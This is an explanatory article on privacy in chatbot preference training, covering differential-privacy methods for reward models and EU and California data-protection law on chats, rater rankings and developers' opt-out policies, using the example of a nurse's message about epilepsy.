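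Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, protects all of one rater's choices together by adding noise during training:

1. The program picks a random batch of raters and calculates a gradient for each of their choices. It averages each rater's gradients, so every rater counts once.
2. It checks whether most raters' averages lie close together, and stops training if they don't.
3. It removes raters whose averages are far from the others.
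4. It averages the rest, adds random noise and adjusts the reward model's weights.

The third step greatly reduces the noise the program has to add, because once the averages are close together, replacing one rater can't move the overall average far. But it may also remove raters who honestly hold a minority preference, because the program always leaves out a rater whose average is close to those of fewer than half the batch. If most raters prefer blunt advice and a few consistently prefer gentle advice, those few could lose their influence on the reward model.

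In the main test, the researchers used the Reddit summaries and treated the data as 1,800 people with 50 choices each. They trained a private reward model, used it to train Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with ones the model wrote before preference training. At an ε of 3, the privately trained model won only 39% of comparisons, so it did worse than it had without preference training. At an ε of 8, it won 63%, but the guarantee at that level would let an attacker go from an even guess to near certainty.

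The paper's tables show the amount of noise but not the loss of accuracy. With 50 choices per person, AUP-RLHF needed less noise than a standard method at an ε of 3 (0.46 against 1.18) and at an ε of 8 (0.19 against 0.75). At an ε of 1 it needed slightly more (2.43 against 2.40), although Zhang, Lei and colleagues describe its noise as smaller in general.

### Protecting the whole record

AUP-RLHF assumes that prompts and answers are public. Cho and Sun protect them too, using a common technique, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). DP-SGD calculates a gradient for each record and shortens it if it exceeds a maximum length, which limits that record's effect. It then adds noise in proportion to the maximum length before adjusting the model's weights.

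Shortening gradients distorts training if it happens often. This is likely when a developer trains the chatbot itself, because a response to which the chatbot assigns a very low probability can produce an enormous gradient. Cho and Sun therefore apply differential privacy only to reward learning. They freeze a language model and train 2,049 new weights that turn its internal representation of a response into a score. The gradients for these weights have a natural upper limit if the representation does, so the program rarely needs to shorten them.

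The method then relies on post-processing, a property that means anything calculated from a private result keeps the same guarantee, as long as the calculation doesn't use the original data again. An unmodified public model writes several answers to a new prompt, and the private reward model picks the one with the highest score. The reward model can only choose among those answers. When one test prompt asked for a company founder's phone number, it picked an invented number from two or four candidates and a refusal from eight or more.

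Using Gemma-2B-IT, Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data and tested on another 8,000. The table shows how often each method favoured the response the rater had chosen. Guessing would score 50%. δ was 0.00001 throughout.

| ε | Private reward model only | Private DPO | Private reward model and private chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.93% | 51.86% | 53.02% |
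| 1 | 59.44% | 51.92% | 52.85% |
| 2 | 59.69% | 51.99% | 52.82% |

Tightening ε from 2 to 0.5 lowered the reward model's accuracy by 0.76 percentage points, about as much as it varied between repeated runs. The table doesn't include the same model trained without privacy, so it doesn't show the total loss in accuracy. Cho and Sun suggest that accuracy barely changes because a model with 2,049 weights can learn only a limited amount, even with very little noise. A larger reward model might be more accurate without privacy, but adding privacy might also reduce its accuracy more.

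The comparison between columns is also rough. The reward model compared scores, while the other two methods compared the probabilities a chatbot gave each response and trained 102,400 weights. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons and a heavy penalty for drift, Cho and Sun's method closed a little over half the gap between the starting model and the best possible one, while private DPO did far worse than the starting model. With only 100 comparisons and a light penalty, private DPO did better than their method.

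None of the three projects therefore gives a simple figure for how much accuracy a working chatbot loses at each ε. The closest is AUP-RLHF's drop from 63% to 39% when ε is lowered from 8 to 3, but that compares stronger privacy with weaker privacy rather than with no privacy.

### The nurse's message under each guarantee

Suppose a rater prefers B to D and the developer protects that choice at an ε of 1. This doesn't protect the nurse who wrote the prompt, because the developer can still train on her message without adding noise, and the model could memorise every word about her epilepsy without breaking the guarantee. Protecting all the rater's choices doesn't help her either. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting only the preference is insufficient when prompts are sensitive.

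Protecting whole records covers a user's message, but the developer has to count the records correctly. A ranking of four answers produces six preference pairs, all containing her message. If each pair counts as a separate record with an ε of 0.5, the guarantee for her message weakens to an ε of 3. With nine answers, there are 36 pairs and the ε rises to 18. The developer can avoid this by treating all the pairs for one prompt as a single record. If the user writes about the same manager every week, the stated ε holds only for a guarantee that covers everything she contributed.

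User-level differential privacy protects a nurse who complains about her manager better than it protects the manager. If ten nurses complain about him, his behaviour appears in ten users' data. Removing any one user's data changes little, so a model can learn about him while every user's guarantee holds. To protect him, the developer would have to treat everything written about him as one unit, which requires first identifying the conversations that concern him.

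The guarantee also has to cover every stage that uses her message. If a developer trains a private reward model on it and then uses the same message as a PPO prompt without noise, the chatbot may still memorise it. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* describes a method for keeping the original text out of later stages. The method learns a preference model with differential privacy, then combines it with public prompts to create artificial preference data. The developer can train on the artificial pairs, or share them, without using the nurse's message again.

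These methods all limit what a result reveals about the data behind it, but they don't hide that data from the raters, who read it before training begins. Even local randomisation disguises only the rater's choice before it reaches the developer. The contractors Cox described, who read whole ChatGPT conversations, would see the same text if OpenAI trained on their ratings with an ε of 0.1. Masking names before raters read a message does change what they see, but it is a separate safeguard whose protection ε doesn't measure.

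### Use in released chatbots

These papers test their methods on simulated data or open research models, and they don't report any developer using differential privacy on the preference data used to train a released chatbot. A company might do so without announcing it.

Anyone assessing such an announcement needs to know ε, δ, the protected unit and the training stages covered. A company could truthfully advertise an ε of 1 for its reward model while protecting only single choices. It could still train the chatbot on the nurse's message without noise and pay a rater to read that message.

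## When the law counts chats, answers and rankings as personal data

In the European Union, a company's data protection duties to the nurse and the rater depend on whether the records it holds are personal data. If they are, the company needs a legal ground for using them, and both people can ask for a copy, seek corrections and sometimes object. A small ε may help to show that a finished model reveals little about anyone, but it doesn't determine whether the chats and ratings used to train the model are personal data.

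The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person".

### The four parts of the European definition

The current reading of those words comes largely from *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). *Any information* includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, and the information doesn't have to be private or sensitive.

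Information *relates to* a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The statement "The nurse has epilepsy" is linked to her by its content. The number of seconds a rater spent on the nurse's message describes a task, but if the vendor uses that number to decide who gets more work, it also relates to the rater by its effect.

A person is *identifiable* if the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to have the means to identify them. Different parties can hold the identifying information, so a developer's data can still be personal even if only its vendor has the list of raters' names. But according to a draft law in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the CJEU disregards a means of identification if the risk is insignificant in practice because using that means is illegal or would take disproportionate time, cost and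 labour.

A *natural person* is a living human being. Neither the hospital nor an AI judge is one, so a ranking made by an AI judge can't be the judge's personal data. If the colleague who had the seizure has since died, the GDPR no longer protects facts about that person, though member states can make their own rules for data about people who have died.

### Three people in one message

The nurse's message is personal data about her, and removing her name changes little for the developer as long as it can link the text to her account. The message is also personal data about her manager, because it describes his conduct and his name or his post on the ward identifies him. He has no account, but the definition doesn't require him to be a customer or to have supplied the information himself. The accusation is also the nurse's opinion, so the same sentence is personal data about both of them.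 The CJEU accepted in *Nowak* that one piece of information can relate to several people.

These overlapping rights can conflict. If the manager asks the developer for a copy of everything it holds about him, the nurse's message falls within his request, but handing it over would tell him about her epilepsy. Under the GDPR, the right to a copy must not adversely affect other people's rights and freedoms, so the developer would have good grounds for withholding at least part of the message. The manager's right would also be hard to use in practice, because he would have to suspect that the conversation existed, and the developer would have to find it without an account in his name.

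The nurse probably doesn't break any data protection rule by writing about him, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities. The developer can't rely on that exemption when it trains a model on what she wrote.

A stricter rule covers the medical facts. Article 9 of the GDPR, quoted in the CJEU's *Schrems v Meta* (2024), prohibits processing "data concerning health" unless a listed exception applies. The company needs such an exception for the nurse's diagnosis and the colleague's seizure, as well as an ordinary legal ground. The manager's alleged unkindness is in the same message but falls only under the ordinary rules. A company can't separate the two kinds of data until a person or a program has processed the text.

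Article 9 also protects raters. It covers biometric data that a company uses to identify someone, which would include many vendors' face checks. It also covers data "revealing" political opinions. A ranking of four recipes doesn't reveal any, but hundreds of choices on political prompts might if someone could use them to work out a rater's party.

### Exam answers and exemplar answers

Peter Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed the same open-book exam four times. In 2010 he asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held about him. It sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed that a script would not generally be personal data. The dispute reached the CJEU, which ruled for Nowak. The court applied the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the core definition of personal data is the same in both.

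The CJEU found that it didn't matter whether the examiner knew whose script it was, since the institute could easily match the candidate number to a name. The court held that the answers related to the candidate because they showed his knowledge and judgement, the institute collected them to assess him, and the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data for the same reasons, and they were also the examiner's own personal data.

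Screening tests for raters, such as the graded writing task that helped OpenAI decide whom to hire for InstructGPT, fit this reasoning almost exactly.

Exemplar answers that raters write after being hired are less like exam answers, because the developer collects them to train a chatbot, not to find out what the writer knows. The CJEU contrasted exams with representative surveys, which seek information that is independent of the person answering, and a developer could argue that it uses raters more like survey respondents. But information can be linked to a person by its content, purpose or effect, and any one of these is enough. A rater's advice on disclosing epilepsy at work still shows the rater's knowledge and judgement, and a vendor that checks the quality of the advice is also assessing the rater. An exemplar answer is therefore very probably the rater's personal data as long as a company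 can tell who wrote it. If nobody can tell any more, instructions for boiling an egg don't relate to an identifiable person, but an anecdote from the rater's life still might.

This status gives raters only limited control over the data. The CJEU held that an exam candidate can't use the right of correction to fix wrong answers, because the errors accurately show what he knew at the time. He could use it if the institute had mixed up his script with someone else's. Similarly, a rater probably couldn't insist on rewriting a poor exemplar answer but could challenge a record that attributed someone else's careless work to them.

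The CJEU also thought that an exam body would not normally need to keep scripts in identifiable form once nobody could challenge the result. By analogy, a vendor would need a reason to keep names attached to answers from a project that ended years ago.

The analogy fails for the questions, because an exam question usually describes nobody, while the nurse's prompt is personal data about three other people. The prompt is not the rater's personal data, just as exam questions are not the candidate's.

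### Opinions, codes and the duty to inform

A more recent case is closer to the way developers send chats to raters. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU considered comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked for their views on compensation and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could match to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB had failed in its duty to inform the shareholders and creditors.

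Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports that the CJEU ruled that personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them. An opinion expresses its author's thinking, so a regulator doesn't have to examine content, purpose and effect separately to link it to that person. The court applied this reasoning even though the comments in the case were about a bank.

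The CJEU also ruled that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for the recipient. If Deloitte had no realistic way of finding out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte, even though it was for the SRB. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments and depended on what the SRB could find out, not on what Deloitte could.

Constantin applies this last point to Project Lily, OpenAI's rating programme. OpenAI collected the conversations and could link them to users, so its duty to inform those users doesn't depend on whether a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. This seems right. Hiding usernames from raters reduces users' exposure but doesn't remove the developer's duty to tell them.

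Under the ruling, a vendor has a weaker case for treating the nurse's message as anonymous. Codes replaced the shareholders' names, but the contents of her message can identify her even to a reader with no key. A vendor that handles the chats on the developer's instructions is also usually the developer's *processor*, so the developer remains responsible as the *controller*, the body that decides why and how to use the data.

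The CJEU applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions, not the GDPR. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the two laws define personal data identically, so the ruling matters directly for private companies. After the case went back to the General Court, a lower court, both parties withdrew, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*. As a result, no court gave a final answer on whether Deloitte could have identified the authors.

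### Whether a bare ranking is the rater's personal data

Neither judgment concerned a ranking such as B, D, A, C. Taken together, though, they support an argument that it is personal data about the rater:

1. The vendor stores the ranking under an account or code that it can match to the rater's name.
2. "Any information" includes opinions and assessments.
3. The ranking is the rater's assessment of four responses.
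4. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
5. The ranking is therefore the rater's personal data, at least for a company that can identify the rater.

A ranking may be personal data about the rater even if, as a developer could object, it is about the responses. The examiner's comments were about Nowak's answers and the shareholders' comments were about a bank, but both were also personal data about their authors.

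The better objection is to the third step. If a rater thinks D is wiser but puts B first because the guidelines require it, the ranking expresses the developer's view, and the CJEU's rule on opinions may not cover rankings that mechanically apply someone else's criteria. *Nowak* concerned comments that reflected the examiner's own assessment, although examiners follow marking schemes too.

Even if this objection succeeds, the ranking can still relate to the rater by its purpose or effect. A ranking used in a vendor's quality checks is information about the rater's performance, no matter whose opinion it expresses. The argument that rankings relate to the rater is therefore strong for those in a vendor's files, where each is linked to a rater's account and may count for or against that person.

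The case for counting a ranking as personal data is much weaker when the ranking has been separated from all information about the rater. Anthropic's 2022 preference data has no rater identifiers, so someone who downloads it will usually have no realistic way to identify the person behind a choice. Anthropic may still be able to identify raters if it kept a key linking them to their choices.

A written comment is easier to classify as personal data than a ranking, because it usually contains the rater's own words. It can also be personal data about other people. For example, "Response C ignores the colleague's seizure" records the rater's opinion and a medical fact about the colleague. The table applies the reasoning of the two cases to different holders of the same record.

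| Record | For a company that can look up the users and raters | For a recipient with no key |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's message with names removed | Personal data about the nurse, her manager and the colleague | Still personal data if the remaining details could realistically identify someone |
| An exemplar answer | The rater's personal data, very probably | Usually not personal data, unless it contains revealing details |
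| One ranking | The rater's personal data, probably | Usually not personal data |
| 500 rankings with a profile of the rater | The rater's personal data | Possibly personal data, if the profile is distinctive |
| A written comment | Personal data about the rater and anyone the comment describes | Depends on the details in the comment |

### When a model counts as anonymous

A trained model is harder to classify because it contains no separate record for the nurse or the rater, and its weights are arguably only numbers that relate to neither of them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, takes the view in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should assess each claim of anonymity individually (EDPB, 2024).

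Global Relay's *EDPB opinion on AI models and use of personal data* summarises the test. It must be very unlikely that anyone could:

- identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into the model
- extract their personal data from the model through queries.

The EDPB lists ways a company might demonstrate this but does not require any particular one. Extraction attempts and membership tests are obvious candidates, and a differential privacy guarantee would also be relevant if it covered the right records.

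The final chatbot would fail the test if an ordinary user could realistically prompt it to reproduce the nurse's message in an identifiable form. A low average memorisation rate doesn't rule that out, because the few messages the model reproduces might include hers. The result may also differ between a closed chatbot and a model whose weights anyone can download.

A reward model outputs only a score, so nobody can ask it to repeat her message. This makes extraction through ordinary queries much less likely, but it doesn't establish that the model is anonymous. Someone who already had her message and the four answers might be able to use the model's scores to test whether they were in its training data. A developer claiming anonymity would therefore need evidence about the reward model as well as the chatbot.

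The rankings alone probably pose less of a problem under this test. A model trained on thousands of raters' preference for tactful answers doesn't identify any of those raters. The risk is greater when a company fits a model to one rater's choices, particularly if it stores the model under that rater's code.

The EDPB's opinion guides regulators but isn't a court ruling. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the opinion also leaves special categories, such as health data, outside its scope. The nurse's diagnosis therefore raises questions under Article 9 that the opinion doesn't answer.

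### The attempt to narrow the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, information wouldn't be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Nor would it become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. Another provision would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stopped being personal for certain organisations.

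Supporters wanted clearer rules for companies that hold data they can't trace to anyone. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also defends the Commission's proposed role, arguing that the body that enforces a law shouldn't be the only one to define its scope. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both changes. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that a definition should state what personal data is, not what it isn't. They also argued that the Commission shouldn't decide the law's scope through implementing rules.

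The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says the definition is unchanged only on the surface, because the new rules are meant to make AI training easier. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

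The two approaches differ when a chat is passed from one party to another. Suppose a vendor can't identify the nurse and passes her message to a freelance rater who lives in Millbrook. Under the Commission's text, the rater's local knowledge would not make the message personal data for the vendor. Under a June draft of the Council's position, if the vendor couldn't rule out that the rater had realistic means of identifying her, both the transfer and the rater's use of the message would count as processing personal data.

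The same draft would create an exception for health and other sensitive data that ends up in AI training "incidentally and residually". Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. If removal was impossible or required manifestly disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. A developer that deliberately selects medical conversations for raters would struggle to argue that the exception covers the nurse's epilepsy, because its collection was not incidental.

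A less prominent change to the right of access could also affect raters. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who abuse that right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might then refuse a rater who asks for quality scores to use in a pay dispute. The Council's June draft refers instead to requests where the company can demonstrate an abusive intention. According to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, the European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights.

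None of this is law yet. Rudl reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which Parliament, the Council and the Commission can negotiate. Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting Parliament's position, opposes changing the definition of personal data. The Council also opposes the change, so the Commission's wording looks unlikely to survive, but the pseudonymisation rules and the exception for sensitive data could still change how companies treat chats.

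### California's definition

The California Consumer Privacy Act uses a similarly broad definition. Personal information includes anything that relates to a particular resident or household, or that someone could reasonably link to them, directly or indirectly. The definition expressly covers inferences a company draws to profile a person's preferences or attitudes. If a vendor inferred a rater's political leanings from their choices, a record of that inference could qualify even if no single ranking did.

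The act excludes de-identified information, which must not be reasonably usable to infer things about a particular person or otherwise be linked to them. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep it that way, publicly commit not to re-identify it, and bind recipients by contract. European law doesn't require a company to make such promises before data counts as anonymous. Even with her name removed, the nurse's message probably wouldn't qualify under either law while its details still pointed to her.

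Since 2025 the act has also specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Whether a model contains personal information under the act therefore depends partly on what someone can get out of it, much as in the EDPB's approach.

California's law covers raters as well as users. An exemption for most workforce data expired at the start of 2023, so employees, job applicants and independent contractors who live in the state have rights over the information that covered businesses hold about them. Small vendors may fall below the act's thresholds. The act also does not protect raters who live in Brighton or Nairobi, even if the developer is in San Francisco.

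## Notice, consent and withdrawal when conversations are reused

If the nurse's message is personal data, the developer has to tell her how it will use the message and have a legal ground for that use. It may also have to stop using the message if she asks.

- **Notice** means telling people what data a company collects, why, and who will receive it. The GDPR requires a company that collects data directly from someone to do this at the time of collection.
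- **Consent** is a specific, informed and freely given agreement that a person expresses through a clear action. In the EU, silence or a box ticked in advance doesn't count, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing.
- **Legitimate interest** is a legal ground that needs no consent. The company must have a lawful aim, need the data to pursue it, and weigh its aim against the person's interests. The person can object.
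- **Purpose limitation** restricts a company from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for another. The GDPR allows a new use only if it is compatible with the original one or has its own legal footing.

People can be given notice of a practice without consenting to it. A shopper who walks past a sign about security cameras has been told about them but hasn't agreed to be recorded. Similarly, a developer could tell the nurse clearly that raters may read her message and still not have her consent.

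When a user mentions her epilepsy diagnosis while asking a chatbot for advice, training a future chatbot on her message is a further purpose. Whether that purpose is compatible with the original one depends on how closely the two are connected, how sensitive the data is, what could happen to her, and which safeguards the developer applies. Her diagnosis makes compatibility harder to establish, though masking her name would help the developer's case.

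### Who owes what to whom

When a developer sends the nurse's conversation to a vendor's raters, the developer is normally the controller. It must give her notice, have a legal ground for processing her data and answer her requests, even if none of its own staff opens the conversation.

The vendor, as processor, mainly owes duties to the developer. The GDPR requires a contract under which the vendor uses the chats only on the developer's instructions, keeps them secure and binds its raters to confidentiality. The vendor must also help the developer answer users' requests, and return or delete the chats when the work ends. If the vendor used the chats for its own purpose, such as training a model to sell, it would become a controller for that use and owe the nurse the same duties directly. The vendor is probably already a controller for its own hiring records, so raters would send it requests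 about them.

The nurse's manager gets much less notice. The developer obtained the information about him from somebody else, and the GDPR excuses it from contacting him if that would take disproportionate effort. The developer would first have to identify him, which would mean investigating people whose names it had just masked. A public privacy policy may be the only notice he gets, and he has little reason to read the policy of a chatbot he doesn't use.

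### Legitimate interest and the nurse's diagnosis

*Project Lily* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's EU privacy policy relies on legitimate interest as the legal basis for training. Improving a chatbot is plainly a lawful aim. Showing that the developer needs this particular data is harder, because the developer has to explain why volunteers' chats, invented prompts or stricter masking wouldn't be enough. The balancing test then depends partly on what users reasonably expect, and Cornelißen thinks very few expected outsiders to read their chats.

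Legitimate interest has served as the legal basis for some AI training in Europe. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from relying on it to train on users' public posts. Private chats are a harder case, since users haven't shown them to anyone else.

The nurse's epilepsy is also health data, which can be processed only under the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. Legitimate interest isn't one of them. Explicit consent is, but leaving a training switch untouched doesn't count as explicit consent. Even if the nurse did consent, she couldn't consent for the colleague who had the seizure.

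### What six developers' policies allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a paper by King, Klyman and colleagues from a 2025 conference on AI ethics, is the most systematic comparison of chatbot developers' rules. It covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened new accounts to collect the documents users see while signing up or changing settings. This gave them 28 documents, which they sorted by hand into categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. A second member of the team checked each person's work. They did not use language models for the sorting because they worried about errors.

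| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | Way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Trains on teenagers' chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | Not stated | Yes | Probably |
| Anthropic | Yes, after a change in 2025 | Yes | No | No, accounts are for adults |
| Google | Yes | Yes, though the paper is inconsistent | No | Only if they opt in |
| Meta | Yes | None clearly stated | Yes | Probably |
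| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company might review interactions and keep them to improve its AI models. For Google, the paper's text describes no clear way to opt out, but its summary table records one. The table seems to be right, since Google describes such a setting in its privacy notice for Gemini. "Probably" in the last column means the researchers inferred the answer because the company accepts users aged 13 and over without describing any special treatment of their chats.

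The retention column also covers only the general rule. King and colleagues found that every developer appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Under its policy, Meta kept information for as long as it needed it for its products, legal duties or interests, so users couldn't tell when a particular chat would be deleted.

King and colleagues name only Google and OpenAI as companies whose policies discussed people reading chats for training. Both warned users not to enter personal information they wouldn't want others to see. But Meta's contractors were also reading chats that year, and reporters who interviewed them identified at least one user from the material they saw. If a company's policy doesn't mention human readers, that is therefore poor evidence that it has none.

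Only Microsoft described removing specific identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. OpenAI and Anthropic said only that they "may" de-identify data. King and colleagues take such permissive wording as a sign that companies train on whatever they haven't expressly excluded. That is a reasonable guess about a company's general practice, but nobody can tell from a policy how many chats the company uses or how often its filters work.

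The study is more conclusive about the documents themselves. In nearly every case, the main policy left out practices that appeared on a secondary page, although California requires a comprehensive description. The researchers needed six documents to reconstruct OpenAI's rules. Splitting up the information helps only if the main policy tells users about anything likely to surprise them, which probably includes the fact that people may read their conversations. Companies could argue that separate pages keep the main policy readable, and earlier research cited in the paper estimated that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take hundreds of hours.

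### Settings in late 2026

OpenAI trains on chats from personal ChatGPT plans, free or paid, unless the user switches off "Improve the model for everyone". Cornelißen, who checked the rules on 15 September 2026, adds that OpenAI excludes temporary chats from training and doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Project Lily exists to improve the models, so business chats probably don't reach its raters, though the leaked documents don't settle this. Authorised staff and outside specialists can still read business chats for support, abuse checks and legal reasons.

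King and colleagues describe the result as a two-tier system, in which organisations get privacy by default and ordinary consumers have to ask for it. A hospital's business plan would keep the nurse's message out of training without her doing anything, but she wrote from her own account, perhaps because she didn't want her employer to see the message.

If a user allows it, Anthropic trains on their consumer chats and keeps them for up to five years. King and colleagues report that the company keeps chats for 30 days if the user has opted out. Cornelißen notes that incognito chats are not used for training.

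Accounts of Anthropic's default differ. Constantin refers to users who "switch the setting on", but Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), a summary of King and colleagues' study, describes training by default unless the user opts out. News reports described Anthropic's 2025 request as a screen that asked users to choose but showed the switch already on, which fits both accounts. The difference matters legally because a user who clicks past a switch that is already on hasn't clearly consented.

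Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and users can change this to three or 36 months. Whichever they choose, Google can keep chats that reviewers have read for up to three years. King and colleagues compared four companies, of which Meta is the least flexible. Meta has offered users in the EU a form for objecting to AI training, because European law gives them a right to object, but they found no clear equivalent in its US policies.

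### Ratings that override an opt-out

A user who clicks thumbs down or picks the better of two answers is doing a rater's job without pay. The rating is useless without the text it refers to, so the developer may collect the conversation as well.

OpenAI has warned on its help page about training that it may train on an entire conversation if a user rates an answer in it, even if that user has opted out. King and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google listed user feedback among their sources of training data. Google's feedback form for Gemini collects the user's previous 24 hours of chats.

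Suppose the nurse switched off training in January, then in March gave a thumbs down to an answer that ignored what happened to her colleague. She wanted to report a bad answer, but under a rule like OpenAI's, her rating also lets the company train on her diagnosis, the accusation against her manager and the colleague's seizure.

OpenAI gives the thumbs buttons as its example of feedback. Choosing between two answers is also feedback in the ordinary sense, and arguably more useful for training because it produces a preference pair. Users who want to keep a conversation private would be wise to skip both.

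Clicking a thumb icon may count as the clear action that consent requires, but consent also has to be informed and specific, and users can't tell from the icon that their click covers the whole conversation. Developers could remove most of the doubt about consent with a short question after the click, asking whether the user wants to share the conversation or only the rating.

### What users know

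It is plausible that most ChatGPT users don't realise people may read their chats, but the direct evidence in Cox's report is the opinion of one person who works with the prompts. That person can see how frankly users write, but people can write frankly even when they know others may read their chats, as WildChat showed.

A survey would need to ask about several beliefs separately, because a single question about whether people "know how their data is used" would miss the differences between them. A user may know that OpenAI trains on chats but assume the process is fully automatic. Another may know that staff sometimes investigate abuse, but not that contractors grade ordinary conversations. A third may know all this and think that deleting a chat reverses any use already made of it.

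On 15 September 2026, the day after Cox's report, Cornelißen searched OpenAI's help article on training and its EU privacy policy for a statement that people read chats, and found none. This is indirect evidence, but if a deliberate search of the two most obvious places finds nothing, an ordinary user is unlikely to have come across such a statement.

### Whether naming service providers is enough

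Constantin argues that *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU's 2025 ruling on pseudonymised comments, settled the important part of the Project Lily dispute. The ruling does establish that OpenAI owed users notice when it collected their conversations.

How much OpenAI had to tell its users is open to dispute. The GDPR requires a company to disclose the recipients of the data "or categories of recipients", so OpenAI can reply that "service providers" is a category and that it didn't have to mention raters or name their employers. It could also argue that users had notice but didn't read it, since its help page on consumer data mentioned data annotation by June 2026. King and colleagues had found a discussion of human review in its policies a year earlier.

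This reply rebuts the claim that OpenAI told nobody, but it is less convincing as a full defence. The GDPR also requires information to be easily accessible and in plain language, and European regulators' guidance asks companies to describe categories of recipients as specifically as they can. "Service providers" could mean a company that rents out servers or a contractor who summarises users' marital problems, and most people would regard the two very differently. King and colleagues found the disclosure after collecting 28 documents, while Cornelißen missed it after checking two, which suggests the information was public but not easy to find.

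OpenAI's late answer to 404 Media changes little, because the issue is whether users could find the help page when they typed their messages.

A user in the EU can ask for more detail afterwards. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU decided that people who request access to their data can normally learn the actual recipients, not just the categories of recipient. The nurse could therefore ask OpenAI which vendor received her conversation. OpenAI could refuse if identifying the vendor was impossible or if her request was manifestly unfounded or excessive.

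### Lawsuits over consent

Two days after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they claim the company misled them about the privacy of their conversations, because outside companies review millions of them without users' consent. "Millions" is an allegation, but a total in the millions is plausible for hundreds of full-time readers.

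OpenAI might respond to the Project Lily case as it did to an earlier privacy suit, in which a Californian user accused it of disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. In July 2026, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss that suit, arguing that she had consented by accepting its privacy policy. If courts accept that argument, the Project Lily case may depend on what OpenAI told users about outside readers in the policy and its linked pages. The argument would be weaker in the EU, where accepting a long policy as a condition of opening an account rarely counts as specific consent.

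Consent also depends on the user being able to agree. On 13 October a mother filed a proposed class action for her two children, aged 12 and 16. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports her argument that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law. According to the complaint, children can open an account by giving a name, stating that they are at least 13 and clicking "Continue", and OpenAI doesn't seek their parents' consent. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports that the suit covers training on this data as well as collecting it. If the terms are void, OpenAI can't easily use them to show that the children agreed.

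Eight US states sued OpenAI the next day. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also accuse it of collecting and using children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks, and Montana brings a claim under its privacy law. These suits concern whether children's consent was valid, a narrower issue than whether adults knew that raters might read their chats.

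Italy's data protection regulator had already fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, over ChatGPT's early operation and not Project Lily. Constantin reports that €9 million was for processing data without an adequate legal basis, and that the regulator also ordered six months of public information advertisements on television and radio. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court, so the decision is weak evidence of how judges would treat human review. The advertising order is still interesting as a remedy because the regulator was trying to reach people who would never open a privacy policy.

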